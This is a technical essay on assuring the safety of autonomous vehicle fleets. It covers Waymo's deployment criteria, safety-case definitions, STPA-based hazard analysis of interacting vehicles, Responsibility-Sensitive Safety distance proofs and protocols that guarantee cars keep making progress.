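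In Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, Waymo published the twelve criteria that it uses to approve new software, new cities and new vehicles. Most concern the AV or the engineering process, such as cybersecurity, compliance with traffic rules and behaviour near pedestrians. Three come closer to the fleet:

- Predicted collision risk: Waymo estimates collisions per million miles at each level of severity and compares them with a human benchmark, taking the planned size of the deployment into account.
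- Impeded progress: it compares improper stops, slowings and strandings with target rates. These cover delays to other vehicles and cars that staff have to retrieve.
- Field safety: staff watch for new sources of risk in daily operation, and the company can suspend all or part of the service.

Of the three, impeded progress comes closest to a criterion for interaction hazards, because it counts harm that occurs without a crash. But a rate doesn't show whether events happened together. Waymo counted 1,593 stops during the 2025 power cut. Averaged over a year at four million miles a week, that would be one stop per 130,000 miles. The rate would be the same if four or five cars had stopped each day on different streets, which few people would have noticed.

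A limit on how many cars may stand for over two minutes at once in the same square kilometre would catch the difference. Favarò and colleagues have not published such a limit, but Waymo may well have one, since they leave out all numerical targets and mention separate reviews of operational readiness and incident management that are not among the twelve criteria.

Waymo's approval process also has a control that acts on the whole fleet. When Waymo's safety board approves a release, it caps the miles the fleet may drive, divides them among cities and introduces the software in stages. The company uses the cap to limit exposure, since fewer miles mean fewer opportunities for harm.

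A cap can do much better than that against overload. In the hypothetical blackout, cutting the fleet from 800 cars to 100 reduces the number of cars left standing by a factor of more than 60. The company has to cap the number of cars on the road at once in each city, because a cap on total mileage would still allow all 800 to be out on the night of the blackout.

Other companies do not have to follow any of this. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how a company should establish that its AVs are ready.

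### "In a given environment"

UL 4600 defines a safety case as an argument that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". Koopman and Widen want to drop the environment from the definition, even though Koopman helped write the standard.

They argue that nobody can describe public roads completely or expect them to stay the same. If many of the hazards are each very rare, developers will keep discovering new ones long after release. In earlier systems, a human kept the system inside its intended environment, as when a pilot decides not to fly into a storm. An AV has to notice for itself that it has left its ODD and then respond acceptably, so the safety argument must also cover what happens outside the ODD.

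In their version, a safety case argues that safety engineering has ensured that the system meets a comprehensive set of safety constraints. Some constraints can apply to patterns of loss, and their definition of risk explicitly includes correlated losses. Twenty AVs blocking one street could then count as worse than twenty separate delays. This would improve how safety cases handle interaction hazards, even if one rejects the argument about environments.

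Defenders of the usual definition can answer that a safety case may specify its environment as long as somebody keeps checking that the specification still holds. UL 4600 already provides for this, since its scope includes changes in the environment and in behaviour over the life of the AV, and its SPIs can test individual assumptions. Koopman and Widen themselves say it has more comprehensive mechanisms than SOTIF for dealing with uncertainty after release.

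In the earlier example, Company B cut the following distance of its AVs from 1.5 to 0.5 seconds, and they began to run into the back of Company A's. If A's safety case had stated the assumption that B's cars stay at least one second behind, and A's rear sensors had measured the gap, A could have detected that the assumption no longer held.

A's fleet drives about 27,000 km a day, including 2,700 km with one of B's AVs close behind. If B first installs the new software on 1% of its cars, A records about 27 km of unusually short gaps on the first day. A can then expect about one collision every five weeks, which leaves time to warn B. The SPI has to count the kilometres driven with a gap below one second, because the average gap would shrink by only a hundredth of a second.

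If B updates all its cars overnight, A can expect nearly three collisions a day from the start, and the SPI gives hardly any warning. The blackout is worse because the backlog builds within minutes. Monitoring works well for gradual changes in traffic, but sudden changes require a design that is safe without monitoring, such as a car that pulls over when it gets no answer. An SPI also cannot test an assumption that nobody has written down, so the objection about rare and unforeseen hazards still holds.

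The two definitions differ most in how a change in traffic affects the safety case. Under the usual definition, A can correctly say that its case was valid for last year's traffic, but that doesn't protect passengers whom B's cars run into. Under Koopman and Widen's definition, the case fails once the AV no longer meets its constraints, whoever caused the change. This creates a better incentive, but it requires acceptable safety in whatever environment arises, and no finite amount of testing can support that claim.

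A workable compromise would still treat the environment as given, but require the developer to list its assumptions about other vehicles, attach an SPI to each, and state what the AV will do if one proves false.

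## Finding interaction hazards before deployment

A developer can monitor an assumption about other vehicles only after someone has written it down, so the hazard has to be found first, preferably before the AV is on the road. Safety engineers have traditionally searched for hazards by asking what might break. This works poorly for interaction hazards, which can arise when every part is working.

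### What a fault tree leaves out

In fault tree analysis, an engineer starts from an unwanted event and works back to the failures that could cause it. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the engineer works in the opposite direction, listing the ways each part can fail and working out the consequences.

Suppose an engineer draws a fault tree for the event "two AVs block a narrow street". Either AV could block the street by breaking down, such as when its motor fails or its brakes lock. If each AV breaks down in one out of 100,000 such meetings, the tree gives a probability of about one in 50,000. But if both AVs always give way to each other, they block the street every time they meet. The arithmetic is correct, but the estimate is too low by a factor of 50,000 because the tree omits the main cause. FMEA would miss it too, since no part of either AV has failed.

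A fault tree can include events that are not failures, so the engineer could add "each AV waits for the other" to the tree. But the engineer would have to know about the problem already, which makes the tree a bad way to discover this hazard, though a good way to record it.

### STPA in four steps

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks for unsafe control actions instead of failed parts. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) describes it as similar to fault tree analysis but covering a broader set of scenarios, including some in which nothing fails. Its four steps are easiest to follow in an example. Two AVs from the same company meet at a gap wide enough for only one, and an ambulance is behind them.

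In step 1, the team lists the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Here the losses are an injury in a crash and the death of a patient whose ambulance arrives late. The hazards are two vehicles in the gap at once (H-1) and vehicles that stand at the gap indefinitely (H-2). A team that omits the patient's death from its losses has no reason to list H-2, and the later steps will not add it.

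In step 2, the team draws a diagram of the control structure, showing every controller and what it controls. Each AV's planning software commands the motor, brakes and steering, and receives feedback from cameras and other sensors. It uses this feedback to maintain a process model, its current picture of the situation. A remote assistant, who can advise the software, appears above it in the diagram.

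**Step 3: unsafe control actions.** The team takes each command and asks when it would lead to a hazard. The University of York's *1.2 Identifying hazardous system behaviour* lists four guide words for this, which here apply to the command "enter the gap":

| Guide word | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The software does not command entry while the other AV is waiting for it | H-2 |
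| Provided | The software commands entry while the other AV is in the gap | H-1 |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The software commands entry so late that the other AV has stopped waiting and started too | H-1 |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The software halts the AV halfway through the gap | H-2 |

Each entry needs a context, because entering the gap is dangerous only in some circumstances. Thomas (2025), in *Developing STPA Scenarios*, gives the example of a computer that shifts a moving car into park, a command that would be harmless if the car were stationary. *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (2024) makes a separate table of contexts for each command to avoid overlooking any.

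In step 4, the team identifies loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could come about. For example, the software might fail to command entry because its process model wrongly indicates that the other AV is about to go. The cameras cannot correct this error because an AV that is about to go looks the same as one that is waiting.

The team might then add a rule that an AV enters the gap after ten seconds if the other vehicle is still standing. This works well when the other vehicle is a parked van or has a patient human driver. But if two AVs with this rule arrive together, both wait ten seconds and then enter. The rule removes the blockage but could cause a collision, because the team considered only one AV's choices.

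An analyst using ordinary STPA could find this mistake by returning to step 3 and considering the new rule and both AVs. Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023) conclude in *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* that STPA is powerful but needs more guidance to handle such interactions systematically.

### Searching for unsafe combinations

Kopeikin, in *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, an MIT thesis from 2024, extends STPA to supply that guidance. The extension, STPA-Teaming, examines what several controllers do together. At the narrow gap, each AV can go or wait, which gives four combinations:

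| First AV | Second AV | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Goes | Goes | They collide, or both brake inside the gap |
| Goes | Waits | The first AV passes, then the second |
| Waits | Goes | The second AV passes, then the first |
| Waits | Waits | They block the street |

Going and waiting are each safe in one row of the table and dangerous in another, so no rule that forbids one of them can solve the problem. The table also separates two of the faults that STPA-Teaming covers, in which no controller acts or two controllers act when only one should. The method also covers faults when one controller hands over to another, and mismatches in authority.

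Analysts need to search separately for timing hazards. The case in the second row is safe only if the first AV has left the gap before the second enters. For two controllers that can each perform two actions, Kopeikin and colleagues count 16 combinations of provided and withheld actions. They add eight orderings, such as one controller starting an action before the other has ended its own.

The number of possible combinations of control actions grows exponentially. If n controllers can each provide or withhold k actions, there are 2ⁿᵏ combinations, even ignoring timing and context. Twenty AVs that can each go or wait have 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. An analyst who spent one minute on each would need about two years of nonstop work.

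Kopeikin limits the number of combinations with an algorithm that uses abstraction, which means replacing many detailed cases with a few general ones. The algorithm also automates part of the search. At the narrow gap, for example, if all twenty AVs are alike, it does not matter which one goes, so the analyst can reduce the million combinations to three: nobody goes, one AV goes, or more than one goes. The first case is a blockage and the third is a possible collision, just as with two AVs.

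This shortcut fails when the AVs are not interchangeable. If one AV is stuck behind another, only the front car can carry out "one AV goes." If AVs from two companies follow different rules, the analyst has to count each company's AVs separately, which gives nine cases, and five companies would give 243. Abstraction therefore works well for a large fleet of identical cars, but less well for a street with a few cars from each of many companies.

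Kopeikin tried STPA-Teaming on a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft and found causes of hazards that an earlier analysis of the same system had missed. This is encouraging, but a second analysis with any method might find something new, because the analyst can build on the first. Bishop later applied STPA-Teaming to laser links between aircraft in *System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System*. Both aircraft must point accurately at each other to maintain the link, so poor coordination between them can interrupt communication, as can a broken part.

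Kopeikin and colleagues also classify relationships between controllers along seven dimensions. One is whether the controllers were developed together or "meet in field". Another is whether they exchange messages, only observe each other, or only predict what the other will do. Two AVs from rival companies typically meet in the field and rely on observation, which makes them harder to coordinate than two cars from one fleet.

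The same classification includes nine dynamics of collaboration, such as a team whose membership changes during operation. AVs at a junction are an extreme case because the group changes every few seconds. In a sample of 101 interactions from aerospace, systems not yet in service had more complex interactions than those already flying. The researchers caution that the sample does not represent all systems, but the trend is plausible, and it would make methods designed for one controller less adequate over time.

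### What controllers need to coordinate

An earlier extension of STPA, STPA-Coordination, helps explain what two AVs lack when both may wait. In the 2017 MIT thesis *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination*, Johnson examines how flawed coordination between decision makers who depend on one another could lead to unsafe control. The method provides four cases of flawed coordination and nine elements to check. It suits a system of systems, in which each member is a complete system with its own controller.

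Four of the nine elements are authority, communication, predictability and common understanding. Here is how they might apply at the narrow gap:

- Authority: does any rule determine which AV may go first?
- Communication: can one AV tell the other that it is waiting?
- Predictability: can each AV forecast what the other will do next?
- Common understanding: do both AVs classify the place as a gap for one vehicle?

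Suppose the company gives its AVs radios so that each can announce that it is waiting. Two AVs could still exchange this message forever, because neither has the authority to go first. A team that equated coordination with communication would install the radios without removing the hazard.

Johnson used the method to analyze the introduction of unmanned aircraft into military and civil flight operations. It gave insight into hazardous coordination beyond that of an official functional hazard analysis and led to further recommendations. Johnson also adapted the method to accident investigation and used it to analyze a Patriot missile strike on friendly forces in the 2003 Iraq war.

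A recent application from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026), reports a study of a five-day course in which operators managed up to three drones each. When the operators switched roles, they sometimes could not tell whether a message was an order or a suggestion from a colleague. Automatic alerts also overwhelmed some operators, who missed cues or responded late. This overload is relevant to remote assistance for AVs, where one person may also have to handle messages from many vehicles.

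Stensrud and colleagues say the method is more complete than ad hoc analysis could be, but they did not run an ad hoc analysis for comparison. They also chose the method after observing coordination problems on the course. Their results therefore show that STPA-Coordination can organize known problems and turn them into requirements for design and training, but are weaker evidence that it would have predicted those problems.

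### A study of robotaxi fleets at junctions

In March 2026, three months after the San Francisco power cut, analysts Pimentel and Guska of the consulting firm Omnex presented an STPA of robotaxi fleets at an MIT workshop. They drew two control structures in *Using STAMP for the Modeling and Control Of Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2026). STAMP, the accident model behind STPA, treats safety as a matter of control rather than of reliable parts.

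The first control structure has one AV and one remote operator, who takes direction from a fleet operator. The second has N vehicles and M remote operators on a shared wireless network, and the vehicles can also communicate with one another. In the first, the operator has only one car to deal with, so nothing in the diagram suggests a queue or operator overload. In the second, an analyst will almost certainly ask what happens when N is much larger than M.

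The study lists four losses:

1. Congestion at a junction
2. Blocked emergency responders
3. Crashes
4. Collisions with pedestrians

Two of the four can occur without a crash, so the list suits interaction hazards better than a collision rate does. Pimentel and Guska add "inadequate control actions" to the usual unsafe ones to cover poor service as well as danger. For example, an operator might give wrong advice about the location or status of vehicles at the junction. The published scenarios include overloaded operators, power grid failure, lost or delayed wireless messages, reckless drivers outside the fleet, and immobilized vehicles.

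These scenarios are sensible, but several of them had already occurred during the blackout, so the study does not test whether STPA would have found the backlog in advance. The slides date the blackout two days late. They also attribute the delays to both a wireless disruption and the power cut, whereas Waymo attributes them to a surge in requests.

The presentation gives only selected results, and its two unsafe control actions each concern a single controller. One is "timid driving behavior" by the AV, with no context for when timidity becomes unsafe. The other is wrong advice from an operator, such as reporting that a red light is green. A more useful entry for the backlog might be "the operator answers a car's request too late when several hundred other cars are also waiting". That entry links the operator's delay to the rest of the fleet and leads directly to a requirement on staffing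 or the number of requests.

STPA cannot provide the figure for that requirement. In the invented blackout, 20 assistants could keep up with a fleet of 100 cars but not with one of 800, although both fleets have the same control structure. STPA can show that overload is possible, but the company needs a queueing calculation to find the fleet size at which it begins. Similarly, a team could use STPA to identify "the AV brakes harder than the car ahead" as unsafe, but it would need the mathematics of string stability to choose settings that prevent amplification.

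Pimentel and Guska propose that the cars in a fleet should negotiate with each other how to behave at a junction when infrastructure fails. They specify that the cars must cope with surges in communication and have fallback rules for when an expected reply does not arrive. The negotiation protocols are still only an idea.

Their analysis also divides the world into vehicles the company can control and surroundings it can only monitor. The surroundings include other companies' cars, pedestrians and traffic lights. This division reflects who has authority, but it leaves no place to analyse two fleets trying to negotiate their way across the same junction.

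### York's method for one autonomous system

The University of York's *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) deals with interaction from the viewpoint of a single system, which could be anything from a car to an insulin pump. Hawkins and colleagues ask developers to begin with a model of the operating domain, a more general version of the ODD, and to identify everything in it that the system might interact with.

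Some interactions are "non-mission interactions", which involve agents that have no part in the system's task. For a delivery robot, handing a parcel to its recipient is part of the mission, but meeting another company's cleaning robot in the corridor is not. The distinction is useful because teams naturally concentrate on the interactions they designed.

The developers then break each operating scenario into steps. Some steps are yes-or-no questions, such as whether an obstacle is in the robot's path. Others are decisions, such as whether to slow down. For each decision, the developers make a table that combines the real state of the environment, the system's estimate of that state, and every available option.

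In their example of a robot that meets an object, Hawkins and colleagues record "stop and wait" as a possible obstruction hazard, whether or not the robot detects the object. This improves on the habit of treating a standstill as safe. They also consider a car that may be hit from behind because it stops at a roundabout for a cyclist who is not there.

SACE can describe the standstill at the narrow gap, where an AV approaches, the other AV is waiting, and the first AV decides to wait too. But the table treats the other AV's waiting as a state of the environment, so when developers choose a remedy, it seems safe for the first AV to go. If the other AV runs the same software, it will stop waiting at the same moment, as happened with the ten-second rule.

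Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that their guidance applies to an individual system, including its interaction with other autonomous systems, but does not explicitly cover the additional implications of several systems collaborating. A developer could partly close this gap by adding a column to York's table for the other AV's next decision, so that the table contains the four combinations from STPA-Teaming.

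SACE also requires developers to check their list of hazardous scenarios. An independent reviewer can examine whether the list covers all relevant agents, decisions and parts of the operating domain, or the team can simulate the scenarios to look for outcomes that the analysis missed. The results support a claim in the safety case that the developers have identified all hazardous scenarios. Arguing for this claim is an improvement on the many safety cases that assume it, though it is a very strong claim to make about a public road.

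### How complete can the search be?

STPA can be complete only relative to its control structure diagram. A reviewer can check that the team has applied all four guide words to every command in the diagram, but there is no similar way to check that the diagram contains every connection that matters.

Some connections between AVs are easy to overlook because they carry no messages. Two cars can compete for the same parking space without communicating, and a robotaxi that blocks a street can drain the battery of the one behind it. A team that draws only commands and feedback may leave out the parking spaces and batteries, and will then find no hazard that involves them. The team can reduce this risk by drawing shared resources as processes that several vehicles affect, but it must first identify those resources.

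Defenders of STPA reply, fairly, that every other method has the same weakness. A fault tree is also limited to the causes its author imagined, and it offers less help in imagining causes that involve no failure. Thomas has developed a formal structure for loss scenarios, meant to help reviewers find what is missing and to give beginners more guidance. It works from the top down, so a team can cover the general types of scenario before going into detail. *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (Thomas, 2024) reports that the approach had already been tested for eight years. The structure makes the search in step 4 less dependent on the analyst's imagination, but it cannot reveal a connection that the team left out in step 2.

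Sources differ on how demanding a thorough search is. Leveson and Thomas (2018) write in the *STPA Handbook* that STPA turned out to be much less costly than traditional methods. *FASR* (2026), which introduces a tool for finding unsafe control actions automatically, describes most steps of STPA as manual work that can be slow and prone to error. Both may be right, since a method can cost less than the alternatives and still take months. Automation should help most when there are many combinations to check, which is tedious by hand, but a tool searches only the model that its users supply.

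There is little evidence that the extensions find more hazards than ordinary STPA. Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, advised the theses by Johnson, Kopeikin and Bishop. Johnson and Kopeikin each designed a method and tested it by comparing its results with those of an existing analysis. A more convincing test would give several independent teams the same system and the same amount of time, have some use ordinary STPA and others an extension, and compare the hazards they found. Even then, finding more hazards would not necessarily make a method better, because some of the extra ones might be trivial.

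A developer can use the combinations before that test, even when the other AV belongs to a rival, a case that *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* considers particularly important. The developer can see that two waiting AVs will block a narrow street from a list of what the other vehicle can visibly do, without the rival's software. The developer can then turn the row in which both wait into a written assumption to monitor on the road, for example that the other vehicle will move within ten seconds if the AV stays where it is.

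## Arguing safety from rules that every vehicle follows

After writing down an assumption about other vehicles, a developer can monitor whether it holds on the road or ask the makers of those vehicles to guarantee it. An assume-guarantee contract commits an agent to behave in a stated way as long as others meet stated assumptions. If every vehicle has such a contract, the contracts together may rule out a collision. The safety case can then rest partly on a mathematical proof, but it also needs evidence that the vehicles follow their contracts.

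The best-known contract for cars is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) as an alternative to counting test miles. They estimated that it would take 30 billion miles to show that an AV causes no more than one fatality per billion hours, and that any change to the planning software would restart the count.

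### Why the proof has to run through time

Suppose three cars follow one another in a lane, with car 1 in front. Car 3 keeps a gap that is long enough provided car 2 never slows faster than 8 m/s². Car 2's maker promises that it won't, but car 2 will slow much faster if it hits car 1. The promise therefore depends on car 2 not crashing, which depends on how car 1 behaves.

On a single road, each car depends on the one ahead. At a junction, where each car may rely on another to yield, the dependence can be circular. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on teams of learning agents, describes the general case, in which each agent's obligation assumes that all the other agents meet theirs.

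Such circular reasoning proves nothing unless it considers the order of events. "A follows the rules if B does, and B follows the rules if A does" is also true when neither car follows them. But if all the cars start at safe distances, a first collision is impossible. Before it, no car would have hit anything, so every car would have slowed only by braking, within its guaranteed limit, and every follower would have had the gap it needed.

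Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' proof is an induction over a sequence of moments. At each moment the distance is safe, and no collision occurs between one moment and the next. Like Abadi and Lamport's requirement that a guarantee hold one step longer than its assumption, the induction works because no participant can be the first to break its guarantee.

### The safe following distance

The main formula in RSS gives the distance a car must keep from the car ahead. The rear car drives at v_r and the front car at v_f. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes at b_max, the hardest braking that the rule allows for, and the following happens:

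1. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond. It may be accelerating at a during that time, so it travels v_r ρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + ρa.
2. It then brakes at b_min or harder, and needs at most (v_r + ρa)²/(2b_min) to stop.
3. The front car stops after v_f²/(2b_max).

The gap has to cover the difference:

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + ρa)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

If the result is negative, the required distance is zero. Comparing the two stopping points is enough when b_min is smaller than b_max. Once the cars reach the same speed, the front car slows faster, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest at either the start or the end.

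With both cars at 30 m/s, ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s², the rear car needs 135.4 metres to stop and the front car needs 56.3, so the gap must be about 79 metres, or 2.6 seconds. Each extra tenth of a second of response time adds nearly 5 metres to the gap, which matters for designs like those in *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026), where part of the driving software runs outside the car.

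If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead, it stops in 45 metres and the gap is 11 metres short. In the worst case, the rear car hits the front car at about 9.5 m/s (34 km/h). Braking at 4.4 m/s² instead of 4 would avoid the collision, but whether the rear car can brake that hard depends on what b_min means. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) defines it as the hardest comfortable braking, which leaves a reserve for emergencies. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) defines it as the least braking the car is capable of, so there may be no reserve. A safety case that uses the formula should state which definition it uses.

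In RSS, a gap shorter than d is "dangerous", and the rear car must make a "proper response". Within ρ seconds, it must start braking at b_min or harder and continue until the gap is safe again. If it is stopped, it must stay stopped. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a computer theorem prover for moving systems to confirm that cars that follow these rules along a lane do not collide.

### From two cars to all traffic

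Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues start from the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care not to harm others. They turn it into five rules: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, give right of way instead of taking it, be careful where visibility is poor, and avoid any crash you can avoid without causing another.

The rules must also define a safe sideways distance. Two cars are in danger only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, because a collision requires both. The proper response depends on which distance became unsafe last. For example, a car that comes up behind another must brake, and a car that drifts towards its neighbour must stop drifting.

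Their theorem is that no collision can occur, however many road users there are, under these premises (some of which are implicit in the definitions):

1. Safe start: nobody sets off while in danger.
2. Compliance: every road user, including pedestrians, always gives the proper response to every other.
3. Physical limits: nobody brakes harder than b_max or accelerates harder than a, and everyone who has to brake can manage b_min.
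4. Measurement: everyone knows the positions and speeds of the road users they can see.
5. Hidden road users: everyone allows for people and cars that they cannot see, and nobody emerges from hiding at an unreasonable speed.
6. Priority: everyone agrees which route has right of way.

The theorem also needs the responses to be compatible, so that no car has to brake for one neighbour and accelerate for another. RSS meets this condition because each neighbour can only impose a limit on the car's acceleration, and the car obeys the strictest limit. If a car also had to speed up when another approached quickly from behind, that duty could contradict the duty to brake for the car ahead, and checking the traffic one pair at a time would no longer be enough.

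Hasuo shows that each RSS rule needs two proofs. The first must show that a car following the rule avoids collisions if the others act responsibly. The second must show that the car itself acts responsibly, so that the others can rely on it. For the following distance, the first is a theorem, but Hasuo calls the second an informal argument because nobody has defined the five principles precisely.

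A manufacturer must also show that its car obeys the rules, which is hard if a neural network plans the route. Hasuo recommends a "simplex" architecture, in which the complex planner drives while a simple module checks the RSS distances. If a distance is about to become unsafe, the module hands control to a basic controller that gives the proper response. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) explains that the planner gets control back once there is a comfortable margin. In scenarios for which somebody has derived a rule, the proof then depends only on the module and the controller working. There are a great many scenarios, and each needs its own rule and proof.

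### Testing the premises

The proof assumes that positions and speeds are known exactly, but sensors make errors. If the AV in the example measures the speed of the car ahead as 30 m/s when it is 29, its gap is almost 4 metres too short. An extra margin covers small errors like this. But Koopman and colleagues point out that there is always some chance of a run of wildly wrong readings, however much the software filters them, so a proof about a real car cannot be absolute.

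Intel, then Mobileye's parent company, paid for the study and employed one of its three authors, which makes its criticisms of the physical limits more convincing. A driver cannot see how good another car's brakes and tyres are, and may not know the state of their own. Two cars on the same road can also have different grip, so they can collide even if both follow RSS. This could happen if the leader brakes in a cleared tyre track and the follower is slightly to one side, on ice.

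Koopman and colleagues calculated the safe gap for two cars at 25 m/s under various conditions, with braking measured in multiples of gravity (g, or 9.8 m/s²):

| Follower can brake at | Leader can brake at | Safe gap |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 g | At most 0.3 g | 1.4 m |
| 0.6 to 1.0 g | 0.7 to 1.0 g | 40.5 m |
| 0.05 to 0.1 g, as on ice | 0.7 to 1.0 g | 695.3 m |
| 0.05 to 0.1 g, as on ice | More than 1 g | 727.2 m |

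No single setting works in all these conditions. A gap of 40 metres is adequate on a good surface but far too short on ice, while a gap of 700 metres would be unacceptable on a dry road. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the ODD into many small ones, each with its own limits on grip and braking, and proving safety within each. The AV then has to determine which one it is in. The researchers concede that this does not remove the uncertainty, but it concentrates the uncertainty in that one task, which a team can test. However, if all the cars in a fleet rely on the same weather service, they may all get this wrong and leave too short a gap on the same icy morning.

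Koopman and colleagues also found that the formula can fail when the following vehicle has better brakes. Suppose a car that can brake at 10 m/s² follows a loaded truck that can brake at only 5 m/s², both travelling at 30 m/s. With the same response time and acceleration as before, the formula gives a gap of zero, since the car would stop long before the truck does. But the car gets 2.1 metres closer before its brakes take full effect, so with a smaller gap it would hit the truck while both were still moving. The original proof excludes this case by requiring b_min to be smaller than b_max, but an engineer entering values for a particular pair of vehicles could easily overlook that condition. Koopman and colleagues provide a corrected formula.

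Human drivers violate the second premise every day. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues observe that many motorway drivers keep gaps well under 45 metres at 30 m/s, so someone will often move into an AV's 79-metre gap. If a driver cuts in 20 metres ahead at the same speed, the AV is not to blame, but RSS still requires it to restore a safe distance if it can. If it brakes at 4 m/s² after half a second, it slows from 30 to about 23 m/s before the gap is safe. Traffic behind then has to react to this 7 m/s drop, and since RSS has no rule about string stability, every car behind can comply and still amplify the drop.

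When other vehicles break the rules, the proof rules out only collisions for which the AV is responsible. This is useful in court, and Hasuo expects it to encourage investment by making a manufacturer's liability clearer. But it supports a much weaker claim in a safety case. A car surrounded by other vehicles cannot escape if they close in, and its passengers will be hurt whoever is responsible.

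### When manufacturers choose different numbers

In the earlier SOTIF example, Company B's AVs ran into the back of Company A's because B assumed a lower limit on braking than A's cars could reach. In RSS, that limit is b_max. In a single lane, the companies have to agree only on this number. The response time, the acceleration and b_min all describe the follower, so its manufacturer can choose them freely and take responsibility for them. When two cars approach each other head-on, each also relies on the other's brakes. At 10 m/s each, with the same values as before, RSS requires a distance of about 41 metres. If one car can brake at only 3 m/s² instead of 4, this distance is 5 metres too short.

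Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the numbers. The car in front would then also be forbidden to brake harder than the limit b_max. Koopman and colleagues object that a strict limit on braking would increase stopping distances and cause other crashes. For example, a car travelling at 13 m/s can stop in 8.5 metres if it brakes at 10 m/s². If a regulator limits its braking to 8 m/s², the car is still moving at 5 m/s when it hits a pedestrian who was 9 metres ahead when braking began. A regulator would probably have to set the limit close to what the best brakes can do, and every follower would then need a longer gap. With a limit of 10 m/s², the gap in the following-distance example increases from 79 to 90 metres.

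### What IEEE 2846 standardises

The engineering association IEEE published a standard on such assumptions, IEEE 2846, in April 2022. According to IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022), the standard contains a minimum set of assumptions about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users in an initial set of common scenarios. The assumptions concern how pedestrians, cyclists, and automated and human-driven vehicles move. A developer can combine them with RSS or another safety model.

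The standard makes a manufacturer consider how other vehicles move, and gives an assessor a list to check. But it doesn't specify what the manufacturer must guarantee about how its own vehicle behaves toward them.

IEEE (2024) offers methods for choosing and validating the values in a separate recommended practice, IEEE 3321. Two companies could apply these methods carefully to different data and get different values, such as 8 and 10 m/s². According to IEEE's *WG*, the web page of the working group responsible for the standard, errors of perception and prediction are out of scope, and following the standard does not guarantee that the whole system is safe. The same exclusions apply to a 2025 amendment.

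MISRA's proposal that organizations publish their important assumptions would help here, especially if each manufacturer also stated how hard its own cars can brake.

### Cars that never collide may never arrive

RSS restricts when a car may move but never requires a stationary car to set off. Two AVs can therefore wait for each other at a narrow gap forever without breaking any rule. In *Rules of the Road*, Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues (2020) note that RSS does not guarantee progress.

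In logic, avoiding collisions is a safety property, and reaching the destination is a liveness property. Induction over time can prove that cars never collide, because a collision would happen at a particular moment and the proof can rule out each moment in turn. A car's failure to ever arrive doesn't happen at any particular moment, so a proof of liveness needs something else, such as a quantity that keeps growing until a waiting car gets its turn.

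Chandra and colleagues report that designers of robot navigation usually treat safety as a hard constraint and liveness as a soft one. This is sensible in open space, where a robot can go around an obstacle, but not at doorways, where deadlocks are common. They also point out that when an ambulance and a delivery robot meet, either order of passing is safe and live. A protocol could therefore satisfy both properties and still make the ambulance wait, unless it also has a priority rule.

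### Protocols that aim at both

The control theorist Richard Murray's group approached the problem in two steps. First, *Towards Assume-Guarantee Profiles for Autonomous Vehicles* (Phan-Minh, Cai and Murray, 2019) gave each vehicle a ranked list of properties to satisfy. A vehicle may assume that all the others rank safety highest and also have obeying the law on their lists, and in return it guarantees to act on its own list. This makes it possible to assign blame, but Cai and colleagues later wrote that it does not necessarily coordinate vehicles whose goals conflict.

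*Rules of the Road* adds the coordination. Cars move in steps on a grid of streets, and those in front take their turn before those behind. If a car is trying to change lanes into space that another car is also trying to enter, it sends that car a request, and the car with more tokens gets the space. A car gains a token each time it fails to make progress and loses them all when it moves forward, so a car that keeps waiting will eventually get through. Cars with equal numbers of tokens compare identification numbers to break the tie, which the robots in the doorway had no way to do.

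The safety argument assumes that every car always has a backup plan of braking to a stop, and that no car does anything that would make its own or another car's plan unsafe. Under these rules, if every plan is safe at one step, every plan is safe at the next. This proof holds in traffic of any density.

The proof of liveness holds only in very sparse traffic. If cars fill all the streets around a block, each waits for the one ahead, and none can move even though all have followed the rules. Cai and colleagues exclude this case by limiting the number of cars. If the shortest loop on the map has 40 grid points, the guarantee covers at most 38 cars on the entire map. They acknowledge that this limit is conservative. In 100 simulated runs on each of three maps, with more cars than the limit allows, they saw no collisions or deadlocks. By the end of the runs, an average of 36% to 77% of the cars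 had arrived, depending on the map, though new cars kept entering throughout.

The proof leaves out much of what makes real streets difficult. It assumes that messages always arrive, that every junction has working traffic lights, that there are no pedestrians or cyclists, and that two cars never have to negotiate an unmarked narrow gap. It also assumes that every car reports its tokens honestly, although a company could get its passengers home sooner by having its cars exaggerate theirs.

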